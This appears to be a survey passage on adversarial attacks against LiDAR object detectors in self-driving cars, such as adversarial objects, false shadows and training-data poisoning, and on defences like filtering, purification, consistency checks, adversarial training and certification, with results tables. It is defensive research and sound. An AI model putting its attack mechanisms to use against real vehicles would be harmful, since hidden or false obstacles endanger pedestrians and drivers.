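| Detector | 32 lines | 64 lines | 128 lines | 128 lines, walking across |
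|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 94.3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 77.5 |
| IA-SSD | 96.2 | 95.0 | 90.3 | 80.9 |
| SAFDNet | 90.6 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| VoxelNeXt | 95.0 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 78.2 |
| HEDNet | 92.5 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| PDV | 93.0 | 85.7 | 81.6 | 72.0 |

The attack succeeded less often against all six detectors as the number of LiDAR lines rose. A denser scan captures the carried object more accurately, but it also gives the detector more points on the person, and the second effect seems to have been stronger. The attack was also less successful when the person walked across the car's view, as a pedestrian does when crossing a road. Cloudy weather and walking speed changed the success rates by about three percentage points at most.

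Li and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed the people who carried nothing, a baseline needed to measure the attack's effect. In CARLA the detectors missed between 4 and 24% of unchanged pedestrians, depending on the scene, but the rate on the test field could differ. A sparser scan would also make ordinary pedestrians harder to detect, so the attack may not account for all of the difference between the 32-line and 128-line results.

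A second useful control would be a person carrying the same objects in a random arrangement. The simulated results suggest that the detectors would often miss this person too. If so, the trial mainly shows that the detectors have not learned to recognise people carrying large objects reliably, a weakness that could cause accidents without any attacker.

### Mirrors and false cars

An attacker can also use surfaces that return little or no light to the sensor. A mirror usually reflects the pulse away from the sensor, which leaves a gap in the scan. If the reflected pulse hits another surface and returns along the same path, the sensor records a point behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the one-way length of that path. For example, if the mirror is 10 m away and the pulse then travels 5 m to a wall, the point appears 15 m away.

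In *Invisible but Detected* (2025), Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues made a detector report a car that was not there. Their attack, Shadow Hack, imitates the empty area that a real car leaves in a scan when it blocks the laser's rays. They trace the weakness to the labels in the KITTI dataset, where 332 of 28,242 labelled cars have no points inside their box and about a tenth have ten or fewer. A detector trained on these examples can learn to infer a car from its surroundings, including its shadow.

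Kobayashi and colleagues optimised the false shadow without gradients, by counting the distances at which it produced a confident false detection. In a simulator, PointPillars reported a false car in nearly every frame between 11 and 21 m, and SECOND-IoU, a version of SECOND, did so between about 8 and 23 m. PointRCNN never reported one. They explain that PointRCNN builds its boxes from points it has classified as part of an object, and a gap contains no such points.

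Shadow Hack also depends on where the LiDAR's rays hit the ground. A false shadow optimised for one sensor worked on another at 4 to 12 m and at 21 to 30 m, but failed between 14 and 18 m, where the second sensor's lines hit the ground closer together. In physical tests, the attack's success rate was 100% at 10 m and 98% at 15 m against PointPillars, and 98% at 10 m against SECOND-IoU.

These rates apply to detectors trained on KITTI, and the simulated tests counted any false box with a confidence of at least 0.1. This low threshold makes it easier to create a false car, and a driving system that required more confidence might ignore some of the false boxes.

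### From recorded scans to vehicles in traffic

The physical tests of LiDAR-Adv, AE-Morpher and OBJVanish measured detection in individual frames, with a few objects at a few sites. None measured whether an automated car would have braked or steered, which depends on the tracker and planner as well as the detector.

The published rates also don't show the order of the misses. AE-Morpher's night trial had a 71.4% miss rate. At ten scans a second, the chance of going a full second without a detection would be only about 3% if the misses were independent, but a single stretch of misses could hide the car for most of the approach.

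The sensors and software also limit how far the results apply today. LiDAR-Adv's road test used Apollo 2.0, and AE-Morpher's physical trials used a 16-line LiDAR and PointPillars. OBJVanish used more current equipment and software, with a 128-line sensor and detectors published as recently as 2024, but its car was stationary. All three tests used LiDAR alone, although many automated vehicles combine it with cameras.

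Kobayashi and colleagues note that commercial robotaxis already carry LiDAR in cities around the world. The trials of LiDAR-Adv, AE-Morpher and OBJVanish show that some adversarial objects and arrangements can still fool a detector when scanned by a real LiDAR, but they did not test a commercial robotaxi's complete perception system or document attacks in public traffic. Estimating the risk to a particular fleet would require repeated drives at normal speeds with that fleet's sensors and software, using ordinary objects of the same size as controls.

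## Filtering and purifying the point cloud

A defender can try to repair a scan before it reaches the detector, which avoids retraining the detector. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, call such defences data-focused and those that change the network model-focused.

Most filters come from research on classifiers, which label one object at a time. The usual test set is ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. Researchers typically sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model, whereas a driving scan has about 100,000 points and many objects. The filters also assume that adversarial points lie off the object's true surface. This is often true when an attacker edits a recording, but not when the attacker puts a real object in front of the sensor.

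### Dropping points

The simplest filter, random sampling, deletes points without trying to identify the adversarial ones. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) deleted 500 of an object's 1,024 points. Each adversarial point has a 49% chance of disappearing, and the remaining points usually still show the shape.

Statistical outlier removal looks for isolated points:

1. For each point xᵢ, compute dᵢ, its average distance to its k nearest neighbours.
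2. Compute the mean d̄ and the standard deviation σ of these distances over the whole cloud.
3. Keep xᵢ only if dᵢ < d̄ + α·σ.

Zhou and colleagues use k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose nine of ten points have an average neighbour distance of 2 cm and the tenth has one of 10 cm. The mean is 2.8 cm, the standard deviation is 2.4 cm and the threshold is 2.8 + 1.1 × 2.4 = 5.4 cm, so the filter removes the tenth point. If five of the ten points have a distance of 10 cm, the mean rises to 6 cm, the standard deviation to 4 cm and the threshold to 10.4 cm, so the filter keeps all ten points. The filter calculates its threshold from the same points it is filtering, so an attacker who disturbs enough of them also raises the threshold.

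### Rebuilding the surface

After removing outliers, DUP-Net passes the remaining points through an upsampling network trained on clean shapes. The network outputs a denser, more even cloud of 2,048 points, which the classifier then labels. The upsampling should fill holes and pull slightly displaced points back towards the surface.

*IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) also begins with outlier removal. A network trained on clean objects then estimates the surface as an implicit function, which gives the probability that a given position lies inside the object. The defence could turn this function into a mesh and sample new points from it, but the mesh tends to lose thin parts. In one example, a chair's mesh had no legs, and PointNet labelled the chair a monitor. The main version of IF-Defense therefore keeps the input points and moves them in 200 optimisation steps. One term of its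 loss draws the points towards the estimated surface, and another pushes close neighbours apart so that they cover the surface evenly.

Diffusion purification first adds random noise to the cloud and then removes it with a trained network. For a point x, the noisy version is

√a·x + √(1 − a)·ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and a lies between 0 and 1. On a scale where the object spans −1 to 1, setting a = 0.99 gives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, five times as large as an adversarial shift of 0.02. The network removes the noise in small steps, each of which makes the cloud more like the clean shapes it learned from. More noise hides more of the attack but also more of the object's detail. A method called Ada3Diff estimates how distorted each cloud is and chooses the amount of noise accordingly.

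### Results against an attacker who ignores the filter

Zhou and colleagues tested their filters on attacks optimised against PointNet alone. The table shows PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 in per cent.

| Attack | No filter | Random sampling | Outlier removal | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.3 |
| Points shifted | 0.7 | 64.7 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| Points added | 12.7 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 62.7 |
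| Three clusters added | 0.7 | 92.0 | – | 87.6 |
| Three small objects added | 2.7 | 92.4 | – | 68.4 |
| 200 points removed | 39.1 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 43.7 |

Outlier removal worked best against shifted points, where the shared assumption is most accurate. It was slightly harmful when the attacker had removed points, because it deleted more of a shape that was already incomplete.

The row with three small objects is the closest to a physical attack. Each added object has its own surface, so its points have close neighbours and don't look like outliers. DUP-Net did much worse here than random sampling. The 92% accuracies after random sampling are higher than those on clean shapes, so this row and the one above it probably come from a different, easier selection of objects. The comparison between the two filters is still informative.

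IF-Defense improved on DUP-Net in the same kind of test, but its results also depended on how much the attack changed the shape. With PointNet, it raised accuracy from 0% to about 86% when points were shifted and from 40% to about 65% when 200 points were removed. Against LG-GAN, an attack that deforms the object, the best version reached 52%. With PointNet++, a successor to PointNet, it reached only 21%, compared with 10% without a defence.

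A filter can also lower accuracy on point clouds that the classifier would otherwise label correctly. Wu and colleagues found that DUP-Net lowered the accuracy of another classifier, DGCNN, on clean objects from 91.5% to 53.5%. Zhou and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they transferred attacks from PointNet to DGCNN, which classified 91.2% of the shifted clouds correctly without a filter and 40.7% with DUP-Net. They concluded that their defence was suitable only against white-box attacks.

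### Optimising through the filter

Early results like these made researchers optimistic. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) reported that simple defences worked against white-box attacks and that 3D classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues argued that attackers would find outlier removal hard to bypass because it isn't differentiable.

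Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) tested that argument in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the attack against the defended system. They observed that outlier removal acts as a mask that keeps some points and deletes others. At every step, the attacker can run the real filter, compute the gradient for the remaining points through the upsampling network and the classifier, and update the cloud. The gradient does not account for how a small shift might change which points the filter keeps, but the attacker sees any such change when the filter runs again at the next step.

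| Part of the system that the attacker optimised against | Accuracy with DUP-Net | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 84.5% | 0.77 |
| Classifier and upsampling network | 74.7% | 0.71 |
| Classifier, upsampling network and outlier removal | 0.0% | 1.62 |

DUP-Net's accuracy fell from 84.5% to zero when the attacker included the whole defence in the attack. The filter forced the attacker to make changes about twice as large on average, but Sun and colleagues describe the changed clouds as almost indistinguishable from the originals by eye.

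The original test also used an attack that was weak for this purpose. A PGD attack that Sun and colleagues call naive left DUP-Net only 5.4% accurate while moving no coordinate by more than 0.01, which would be 2 cm on a 4 m car scaled to span −1 to 1. They attribute the attack's success to the upsampling network, which was meant to repair the cloud but is sensitive to small shifts of many points.

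Sun and colleagues also broke GvG-PointNet++, a classifier that discards suspicious parts of the cloud. The network predicts the whole object's centre from each local group of points and ignores groups whose predictions are too far from the actual centre. The original evaluation used an attack that targeted only the classification loss. Sun and colleagues instead maximised the error in the predicted centres, which made the defence discard so many genuine groups that too little remained to classify. When changes to each coordinate were limited to 0.05, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 5.4% under the original type of attack. With a limit of 0.01, accuracy was 17.9% under their attack and 30.6% under the original type.

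The same method should also work for attacks that use a mesh. If a LiDAR detector used outlier removal, the attacker could scan the simulated object, apply the filter and backpropagate the gradient through the remaining points. IF-Defense and diffusion purification involve many more steps, so an exact gradient would take a lot of computation and might be unstable. An attacker could instead try Athalye and colleagues' method, which approximates only the backward pass.

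### Smooth changes and high-frequency noise

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, designed a purifier for newer attacks, which spread small changes over the surface instead of creating obvious outliers. PWAVEP links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and treats the points' coordinates as signals on the resulting graph. For a signal h, such as the displacement of each point along one axis, the roughness is

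Σ (hᵢ − hⱼ)²,

summed over all linked pairs. If an attack moves every point 1 cm to the right, the roughness is zero. If it moves one point 1 cm to the right and its neighbour 1 cm to the left, that pair alone contributes 4 cm². Rough changes have high frequencies on the graph, and smooth ones have low frequencies.

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants to stay inconspicuous will prefer high frequencies, because a change of the same total size then distorts the overall shape less. PWAVEP uses this as follows:

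1. Decompose the coordinates into wavelets, components that each describe one range of frequencies around one point.
2. Score each point by how strongly its high-frequency components affect the classifier's loss and by how unusual its distance to its neighbours is.
3. For the points that rank in the top 10% but not the top 1%, set the most influential high-frequency component to zero.
4. Rebuild the cloud and delete the top 1% of points.

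Li and colleagues tested PWAVEP with four classifiers, two object datasets and five attacks. Without a defence, accuracy was below 10% in all 40 combinations. With PWAVEP, accuracy was 66 to 99%, compared with 59 to 95% for outlier removal and 51 to 97% for Ada3Diff, which they re-implemented because its code was unavailable. PWAVEP reduced accuracy on clean objects by about one percentage point.

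A much simpler filter that removes all frequencies above a fixed limit achieved 60 to 98% accuracy. This supports the claim that the five attacks are mostly high-frequency, but it also means that PWAVEP's success depends on attackers continuing to use high frequencies. HiT-ADV, which hides deformations in strongly curved parts of the object, was already harder to remove. On the ShapeNet collection, PWAVEP reached 73 to 86% accuracy against HiT-ADV and at least 90% against each of the other attacks.

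The attackers in these tests knew the classifier completely but did not optimise through PWAVEP, so the results don't measure its resistance to adaptive attacks. An obvious adaptive attack would penalise roughness and change the shape in broad, smooth bulges. Attacks with physical objects already do something similar. For example, LiDAR-Adv's smoothness penalty applies the same formula to the displacements of a mesh's vertices, which also moves the change into the frequencies PWAVEP leaves alone.

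### A purifier for driving scans

*Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, August 2025) presents DU-AP, a purifier for whole scans. DU-AP protects a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every point instead of drawing boxes around objects. The network's input is a range image with one row for each laser line, one column for each horizontal direction, and a distance in each pixel.

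The attack directly changes the distances stored in the pixels, up to a limit ε. Changing a pixel moves its point along that point's own ray, so the result fits the sensor's geometry better than an attack that shifts points in any direction. It was also about twice as damaging as an attack on the 3D points, which loses part of its effect when the software converts the points to pixels.

For an attacked image Yₙ, DU-AP looks for the image Y that minimises

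½‖Yₙ − Y‖² + λ·R(Y) + μ‖∇ₕY‖².

The first term keeps Y close to the measured image, R is a learned measure of how much Y differs from a normal scan, and the last term penalises differences between horizontal neighbours. DU-AP approximates the solution in five rounds, each combining an optimisation step with a small denoising network. DU-AP has about 50,000 parameters, compared with 4 million in the segmentation network, and it ran on a demonstration vehicle with a 16-line LiDAR.

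The table shows results on SemanticPOSS, a dataset recorded on a campus. IoU here measures the overlap between the points the network assigns to a class and the points that belong to it. ATOP is a purifier based on a generative network, and adversarial training means training on attacked scans.

| | ε = 3 | ε = 6 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.344 |
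| Adversarial training | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.432 |
| ATOP | 0.458 | 0.445 | 0.438 |
| DU-AP | 0.471 | 0.460 | 0.451 |

The paper claims that DU-AP restores over 60% of the lost IoU, but these figures give 57 to 59%. The attack's loss includes only the segmentation network, so the attack does not account for the purifier. This omission matters even more than it did for DUP-Net, because DU-AP is differentiable and an attacker could compute gradients through it without approximation.

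Gkillas and colleagues also cite diffusion models that purify raw points, features or voxels for LiDAR detectors. They consider such models too large for onboard computers, where the purifier would have to finish before the detector could start.

### From one object to a whole scan

The filters designed for single objects rely on fairly even point spacing, which a driving scan doesn't have. Suppose that the average distance between neighbouring points is 4 cm for 90% of a scan's points and 17.5 cm for the other 10%, which are far away. With DUP-Net's settings, the threshold is 9.8 cm. If the rays are 0.2 degrees apart and the surface squarely faces the sensor, the filter would delete every point more than about 28 m away, including all those on distant cars.

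A threshold that grows with distance would avoid this, but it would still miss some shifted points. At 20 m, points on the same laser line are 7 cm apart and the lines are 14 cm apart. If an attacker moves a point 10 cm up towards the next line, its two nearest neighbours are 4 and 8 cm away. Its average neighbour distance falls from 7 cm to 6 cm, so the point looks less isolated. If the attacker moves it 10 cm towards the sensor instead, the average rises to 12 cm, which a filter is more likely to detect.

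Random sampling is also risky, because deleting half the scan would leave a car that has only ten points with about five. DUP-Net's upsampling would need changes too. As Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari point out, it may have to reproduce the sensor's horizontal lines, since LiDAR detectors aren't designed for evenly spread point clouds.

They discuss, but do not test, which of their own heuristic attacks on detectors a filter might stop. They expect filters to help most against attacks that add points, and less against attacks that move an object's outer points towards its centre, because these already damage the outline and deleting points could make it worse.

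Dense clusters are also likely to pass an outlier filter, because their points have many near neighbours. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes an attack that uses such a cluster, an optimised patch of 250 points, to poison a detector's training data. The attacker adds the patch to cars in a few training scans and leaves the labels correct, so the detector learns to associate the patch with cars. When the patch later appears on a pedestrian or cyclist, the detector often reports a car. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, this worked against PointPillars in 73% of cases. Cleaning a scan can't remove what the detector has already learned, although a filter that deleted the patch could stop the attack from working on that scan.

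### When the object is real

An outlier filter has no measurement error to correct in a solid adversarial object, because every point lies on a real surface and on the ray that produced it. The points are also usually spaced about as closely as those on the car beside the object. A jagged object may return a few isolated points from its spikes, which the filter might delete. AE-Morpher's rebuilt objects have flat faces and would return even fewer isolated points.

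If the filter deleted an adversarial object, the effect would depend on what the attacker wanted to hide. Removing the points of an object on a car's roof would help, because the car's own points would remain. In LiDAR-Adv, the adversarial object is itself the obstacle on the road, so deleting its points would hide it, as the attacker intended. A filter cannot distinguish these cases, and deleting every unusual shape would also remove ladders, loose cargo and debris.

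Purifiers that rebuild shapes have a similar problem, because they replace the measured cloud with one closer to the clean examples they were trained on. If an unusual object is in the road, the rebuilt cloud is less accurate than the measurement. IF-Defense and PWAVEP were weaker against attacks that deform the shape, which suggests that they would have difficulty with an adversarial mesh even where rebuilding is harmless.

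This is an inference from other kinds of attack. The experiments with DUP-Net, IF-Defense and PWAVEP use point clouds of single objects, and DU-AP's benchmark tests use edited range images, so none measures the effect on a scanned adversarial object. A direct test would apply each filter to scans of cars carrying an optimised rooftop object, a plain sphere of the same size, or ordinary cargo, and would also count how many real obstacles the filter removed.

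### Occlusion, shadows and motion

Physical-consistency checks test whether a scan could have come from solid objects, rather than whether individual points look unusual. They mainly target spoofing. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari think these checks are less likely than ordinary filters to damage a clean scan, but harder to implement.

CARLO, the occlusion check in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun et al., 2020), uses the fact that a solid object blocks the laser. Suppose a detector reports a car 10 m ahead, with a rear 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. If the LiDAR's rays are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, about 1,100 of them point at the car. If a spoofer has injected 140 points, about 960 rays may still pass through the supposed car and return from the road or buildings behind it, which is more than a real car could let through.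 The check weakens as spoofers improve, because an attacker who controls 1,000 points could fill almost the whole outline.

The same paper proposes a second defence, sequential view fusion. It segments the scan as seen from the sensor, where violations of occlusion are easiest to recognise, and passes the result to the detector. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari doubt that it would help against removed points, which leave little trace in that view. They also describe a check by Yang and colleagues that compares the distances between adjacent laser beams, which differ for injected points. The check should also expose points that an attacker has shifted off their rays, but not points that stay on them.

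Shadow checks, such as Shadow-Catcher, examine the area behind a detected object. An object 1 m high and 10 m from a sensor mounted at 1.8 m hides the road behind it up to 22.5 m from the sensor. Returns from the road within that area suggest that the object is false. Shadow Hack's imitation shadow could pass this check and make the false car seem real. Requiring points on the object as well would expose the attack, but would reject any real car that returns no points.

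If the points on a car have a gap and nothing stands in front of the car, an attacker may have removed the missing points. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari suggest using such gaps to find the missing area and rebuild it with a generative model. However, mirrors and dark surfaces also produce gaps.

Checks across frames compare an object's movement with that of the car. If the car travels at 10 m/s and scans ten times a second, a stationary obstacle ahead should come 1 m closer with each scan. Spoofed points that jump about between scans would fail this test. Points that stay 10 m ahead might pass, because they move like another car travelling at the same speed. The simulated injections in *ATLAS* stay at a fixed place on the road, so they get closer as a parked car would.

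None of these checks is likely to stop a solid adversarial object. It blocks the laser's rays, casts a complete shadow, and either moves with the car carrying it or stays where the attacker left it. The scan is therefore physically consistent, and the error arises only when the detector interprets it.

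## Detector design and training as defences

Besides filtering scans or checking them for consistency, a defender can change how the detector interprets them. Tu and colleagues tested this in 2020 by retraining PIXOR on data that included cars with objects on their roofs. They reasoned that rooftop cargo is rare in the original training data, so the detector had hardly learned what a loaded car looks like.

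### Training with cargo on the roof

Their first defence, data augmentation, put a random object on one car in each training scan. To make an object, they drew 50 to 200 points from a Gaussian distribution and joined them into tetrahedra. They then removed up to 300 tetrahedra from the outside without splitting the shape, and used the watertight (hole-free) surface of what was left.

Their second defence was adversarial training, which trains the detector on the attacks that currently work best against it. In its full form, it chooses the detector's weights θ to solve

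minimise over θ: average of max L(θ, x + δ),

where L is the detector's loss on a scan x and the maximum is over every change δ that the attacker may make. Finding that maximum means running a complete attack for every update of the detector, which Tu and colleagues considered too expensive. They instead changed the mesh by one step per update and started again from a new random mesh every 30 steps.

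They then optimised new objects against each retrained detector, so the attacks were adaptive. The table shows the percentage of cars hidden. The first two columns repeat the earlier results for the original PIXOR.

| Object | Original PIXOR, unmodified object | Original PIXOR, optimised | After augmentation, optimised | After adversarial training, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shape | – | 77.3 | 14.4 | 10.8 |
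| Couch | 23.3 | 68.6 | 12.4 | 5.6 |
| Canoe | 26.9 | 59.5 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Table | 18.9 | 48.0 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| Cabinet | 20.7 | 54.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Chair | 14.1 | 23.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| Bike | 19.6 | 32.4 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

The defences cost almost nothing on clean scans. PIXOR's AP was 74.37 before retraining, 74.92 after augmentation and 73.97 after adversarial training.

All six optimised everyday objects hid fewer cars from the augmented detector than their unmodified versions had hidden from the original detector. An optimised couch hid 12.4% of cars from the augmented detector, while an ordinary couch had hidden 23.3% from the original. Much of PIXOR's weakness therefore seems to have been unfamiliarity with cargo in general, which training on random shapes can correct without imitating any particular attack.

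This helps explain why random shapes worked nearly as well as adversarial ones. The two training sets were also fairly similar, because adversarial training started with meshes from the same random generator and changed each one for at most 30 steps. PIXOR's cells block gradients, so these steps presumably came from the genetic algorithm, which needs far more than 30 generations to finish a shape.

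Adversarial training had the lower rate in all seven rows, but every row compares the same two detectors. For the free shape, the gap is 3.6 percentage points. Two undefended PIXOR detectors that were identical except for their random seeds differed by 5.2 points, so one training run per defence isn't enough to show which is better.

The same genetic algorithm found the free shapes that hid 14.4% and 10.8% of cars. It may have missed more harmful shapes, particularly if retraining made the search harder. A repeat of the test on the density version of PIXOR could also use a gradient-based attack. Tu and colleagues don't report how many cars a plain sphere hides from the retrained detectors, so some of the remaining failures may not depend on optimising the shape.

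The experiment covers one detector, one dataset and one position, the centre of the roof. AdvLo found more harmful positions around the edges of a car, and training with rooftop cargo may not help there. Cheng and colleagues' gradient-based attack would be a good test of whether the defence works on other detectors.

### How the detector represents the points

Tu and colleagues made PIXOR more robust to rooftop objects by replacing its occupied-or-empty cells with the learned pillars of PointPillars. But the same kind of encoding is a weakness when an attack moves points. PointPillars describes each point by its position, its intensity, and its offsets from the mean of the points in its pillar and from the pillar's centre. Zhang, Hou and Yuan retrained it with different combinations of these features and attacked each version with PGD. The table shows the percentage of its clean mAP that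 each version kept under attack.

| Offsets included | Points moved up to 5 cm | Points moved up to 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 64.3 |
| From the mean of the points | 49.7 | 25.2 |
| From the pillar's centre | 36.5 | 11.6 |
| Both (standard) | 32.9 | 7.3 |

Without the offsets, PointPillars was about as robust as the voxel detectors. Changing the pillar width between 8 and 20 cm made no consistent difference. The offsets probably make the detector more vulnerable because they are so small. A 5 cm shift hardly changes a coordinate of 20 m, but in a pillar 16 cm wide, a point's offset from the centre is at most 8 cm along either horizontal axis, so the same shift can change it substantially. Dropping the offsets seems a simple defence, but these are relative figures and don't show how much it reduces accuracy on clean data.

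PointRCNN generates many proposals, which may have helped it detect nearby cars despite adversarial objects on their roofs. These proposals offer little protection when the attacker can move the points that generate them. When points were shifted by up to 10 cm, PointRCNN kept only 14% of its mAP.

In newer detectors too, objects close to the sensor were vulnerable to attacks that moved points. Chandorkar and colleagues divided objects into those within 20 m, at 20 to 35 m and at 35 to 50 m. Nearby objects were usually harder to attack, but attacks that moved points or disrupted internal features worked at all three distances. The team attributes this to detectors memorising the typical shapes and point densities in their training data. The results fit this explanation, but testing it directly would require varying the training data.

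### Training on altered scans

A defence that needs less computation than retraining is to transform each scan before detection and reverse the transformation on the predicted boxes. When Zhang, Hou and Yuan rotated attacked scans by 22.5 degrees, PointPillars kept 59.5% of its clean mAP, compared with 7.3% without the rotation. When the attacker optimised the points on the rotated scan, the figure fell to 7.7%. Flipping, scaling, added noise and outlier removal also gave no substantial protection against an attacker who knew about them.

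They therefore turned to adversarial training, using shifts of up to 5 cm and a single attack step per scan to save time. They also developed a variant called balanced adversarial focal training (BAFT), which trains on clean and attacked scans together and gives more weight to whichever currently has the larger loss. It first converts the two losses to shares,

p_clean = e^(−L_clean)/(e^(−L_clean) + e^(−L_adv)), p_adv = 1 − p_clean,

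then computes −(1 − p)²·log p + 0.5 for each share and scales the two results to sum to 1. If the clean loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 2, the shares are 0.73 and 0.27, and the final weights are 0.30 for the clean loss and 0.70 for the adversarial one.

The table shows mAP on KITTI for five of the eight detectors. The attacked scans have shifts of up to 10 cm, and AT stands for ordinary adversarial training.

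| Detector | Clean, normal | Attacked, normal | Clean, AT | Attacked, AT | Clean, BAFT | Attacked, BAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 69.6 | 49.3 | 65.6 | 85.0 | 70.4 | 77.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 71.0 | 35.4 | 73.3 | 60.5 | 75.2 | 67.5 |
| PointPillars | 67.2 | 4.9 | 64.7 | 47.2 | 65.2 | 44.9 |
| 3DSSD | 71.5 | 13.6 | 69.9 | 34.7 | 71.3 | 31.8 |
| PointRCNN | 72.6 | 10.5 | 70.9 | 38.4 | 72.3 | 35.2 |

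After adversarial training, SECOND scored higher on attacked scans (85.0 mAP) than on clean ones (65.6 mAP). Two other detectors, PDV and Part-A², also scored higher under attack. An attacker can always leave a scan unchanged, so SECOND's worst-case mAP can't exceed 65.6.

One plausible explanation is that the detectors learned to use the attack itself to locate objects. The attacker computes the shifts from the true boxes, so the directions of the shifts contain information about where the boxes are. A detector trained on many scans altered by the same one-step method can learn to use that information. It would then be accurate on scans attacked the same way without being robust to other attacks. The voxel detectors' misleading gradients could add to the effect.

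The results for PointPillars, 3DSSD and PointRCNN are more believable, because all three still do worse on attacked scans than on clean ones. PointPillars' mAP under attack rose from 4.9 to 47.2, still about 17 points below its clean score. A stronger attack on the retrained detector might lower the mAP further.

Across all eight detectors, adversarial training on moved points changed clean mAP by between −4.3 and +2.3 points, with an average loss of 1.9. BAFT raised it by 0.3 on average. Clean mAP fell much more when Zhang, Hou and Yuan trained on added points. PointRCNN's fell from 72.6 to 36.9, and its mAP under attack also fell, from 56.8 to 30.4. The results for 3DSSD were similar. BAFT reduced the losses, but PointRCNN's clean mAP was still only 63.1, and both detectors had lower mAP under attack than after normal training.

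Recent work on training has mostly addressed accidental damage to scans. *INTACT* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a teacher network to identify the most important points, then trains the detector on scans in which those points are missing or displaced. The displacement gradually grows during training, while the share of affected points falls from 90% to 50%. The tests include two newer detectors, CenterFormer and TED. With half the points missing, the training raised TED's score for cars on KITTI from 72.5 to 77.8, almost matching its score of 78.1 on clean scans, and PointPillars' score from 56.1 to 75.8.

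These detection tests use random deletion and Gaussian noise, so they don't measure resistance to an attacker who optimises against the retrained detector. *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (Batten and Lomuscio, 2025) also uses adversarial training to prepare detectors for rain, snow and fog.

Chandorkar and colleagues recommend training future detectors on adversarial scans. Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari would first improve ordinary training. The six detectors they tested withstood random shifts of randomly selected points, but none was robust when the attack moved such points towards the object's centre, which requires no optimisation. Tu and colleagues' success training with random meshes supports starting with simple, varied examples, at least for rooftop cargo.

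### From moved points to solid objects

Training on moved points would be more useful if it also protected detectors from adversarial objects. There is some indirect evidence that the two kinds of robustness are related. The table combines Zhang, Hou and Yuan's results for 10 cm point shifts with Cheng and colleagues' results for a rooftop object, both on KITTI.

| Detector | mAP kept when points move | 3D AP lost to a rooftop object |
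|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | 80.2% | 29.8% |
| SECOND | 70.8% | 17.2% |
| PV-RCNN | 49.8% | 30.7% |
| PointRCNN | 14.4% | 37.3% |
| PointPillars | 7.3% | 44.3% |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Voxel R-CNN and SECOND. If they were unrelated, a match at least this close would occur about 4% of the time. However, both attacks rely on gradients, which work poorly on voxel detectors, and this shared weakness may make those detectors look more robust than they are in both rankings. The match is also weaker when Cheng and colleagues evaluate the boxes in bird's-eye view.

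Training against one attack doesn't necessarily protect against the other, even if some designs resist both. With the ray spacing used in the earlier examples, an object 1.4 m wide and 1 m high can return about 140 points at 20 m, some of them a metre above the roof. Training on 5 cm shifts includes no such change. Zhang, Hou and Yuan's training on added points doesn't come much closer to reproducing it, because each new point starts as a copy of an existing one and moves at most 5 cm.

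They tested each retrained detector against the kind of attack used in its training, and Tu and colleagues tested theirs only against rooftop objects. To test directly whether training against one kind of attack protects against the other, researchers could train one detector on moved points and another on random rooftop meshes, then run both attacks on each detector.

### What a certificate guarantees

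The defences so far are empirical, so a stronger attack may still break them. *ScAR* (2023) lists three ways to improve robustness: adversarial training, regularisation (adding a term to the training loss) and certified defences. A certified defence provides a proof that no change to a given input within a stated limit can alter the model's output.

One common method is randomised smoothing. The defender makes many copies of a point cloud, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If a class wins with probability p, which must be above one half, no attacker can change the result while the total shift satisfies

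√(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) < σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where δᵢ is the shift of point i and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 5 cm and p = 0.99, the limit is 11.6 cm. An attacker could move one point by almost that much, or 100 points by almost 1.2 cm each.

*PointGuard* (2021) notes that this guarantee holds only if the number of points stays the same. The guarantee also covers very few points when they can move anywhere. If k points each move by up to η, the greatest distance possible in the space, the total shift can reach η√k. *PointCert* (2023) therefore converts a smoothing limit γ into γ²/η² points, rounded down. In a scan 100 m across, a limit of 11.6 cm covers no freely moving points.

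Voting over groups of points avoids this problem. Suppose a fixed rule assigns each point to one of 400 groups according to its coordinates, and a classifier labels each group separately. If it labels 300 groups "car" and 100 "pedestrian", an attacker has to change 100 labels to create a tie. Adding or deleting a point affects one group, so 99 such changes can't alter the result. Moving a point can affect two groups, so the guarantee covers 49 moved points. *PointCert* provides a deterministic guarantee of this type, while *PointGuard* votes over random samples of the points. Both cover added, deleted and modified points, however far a point is moved.

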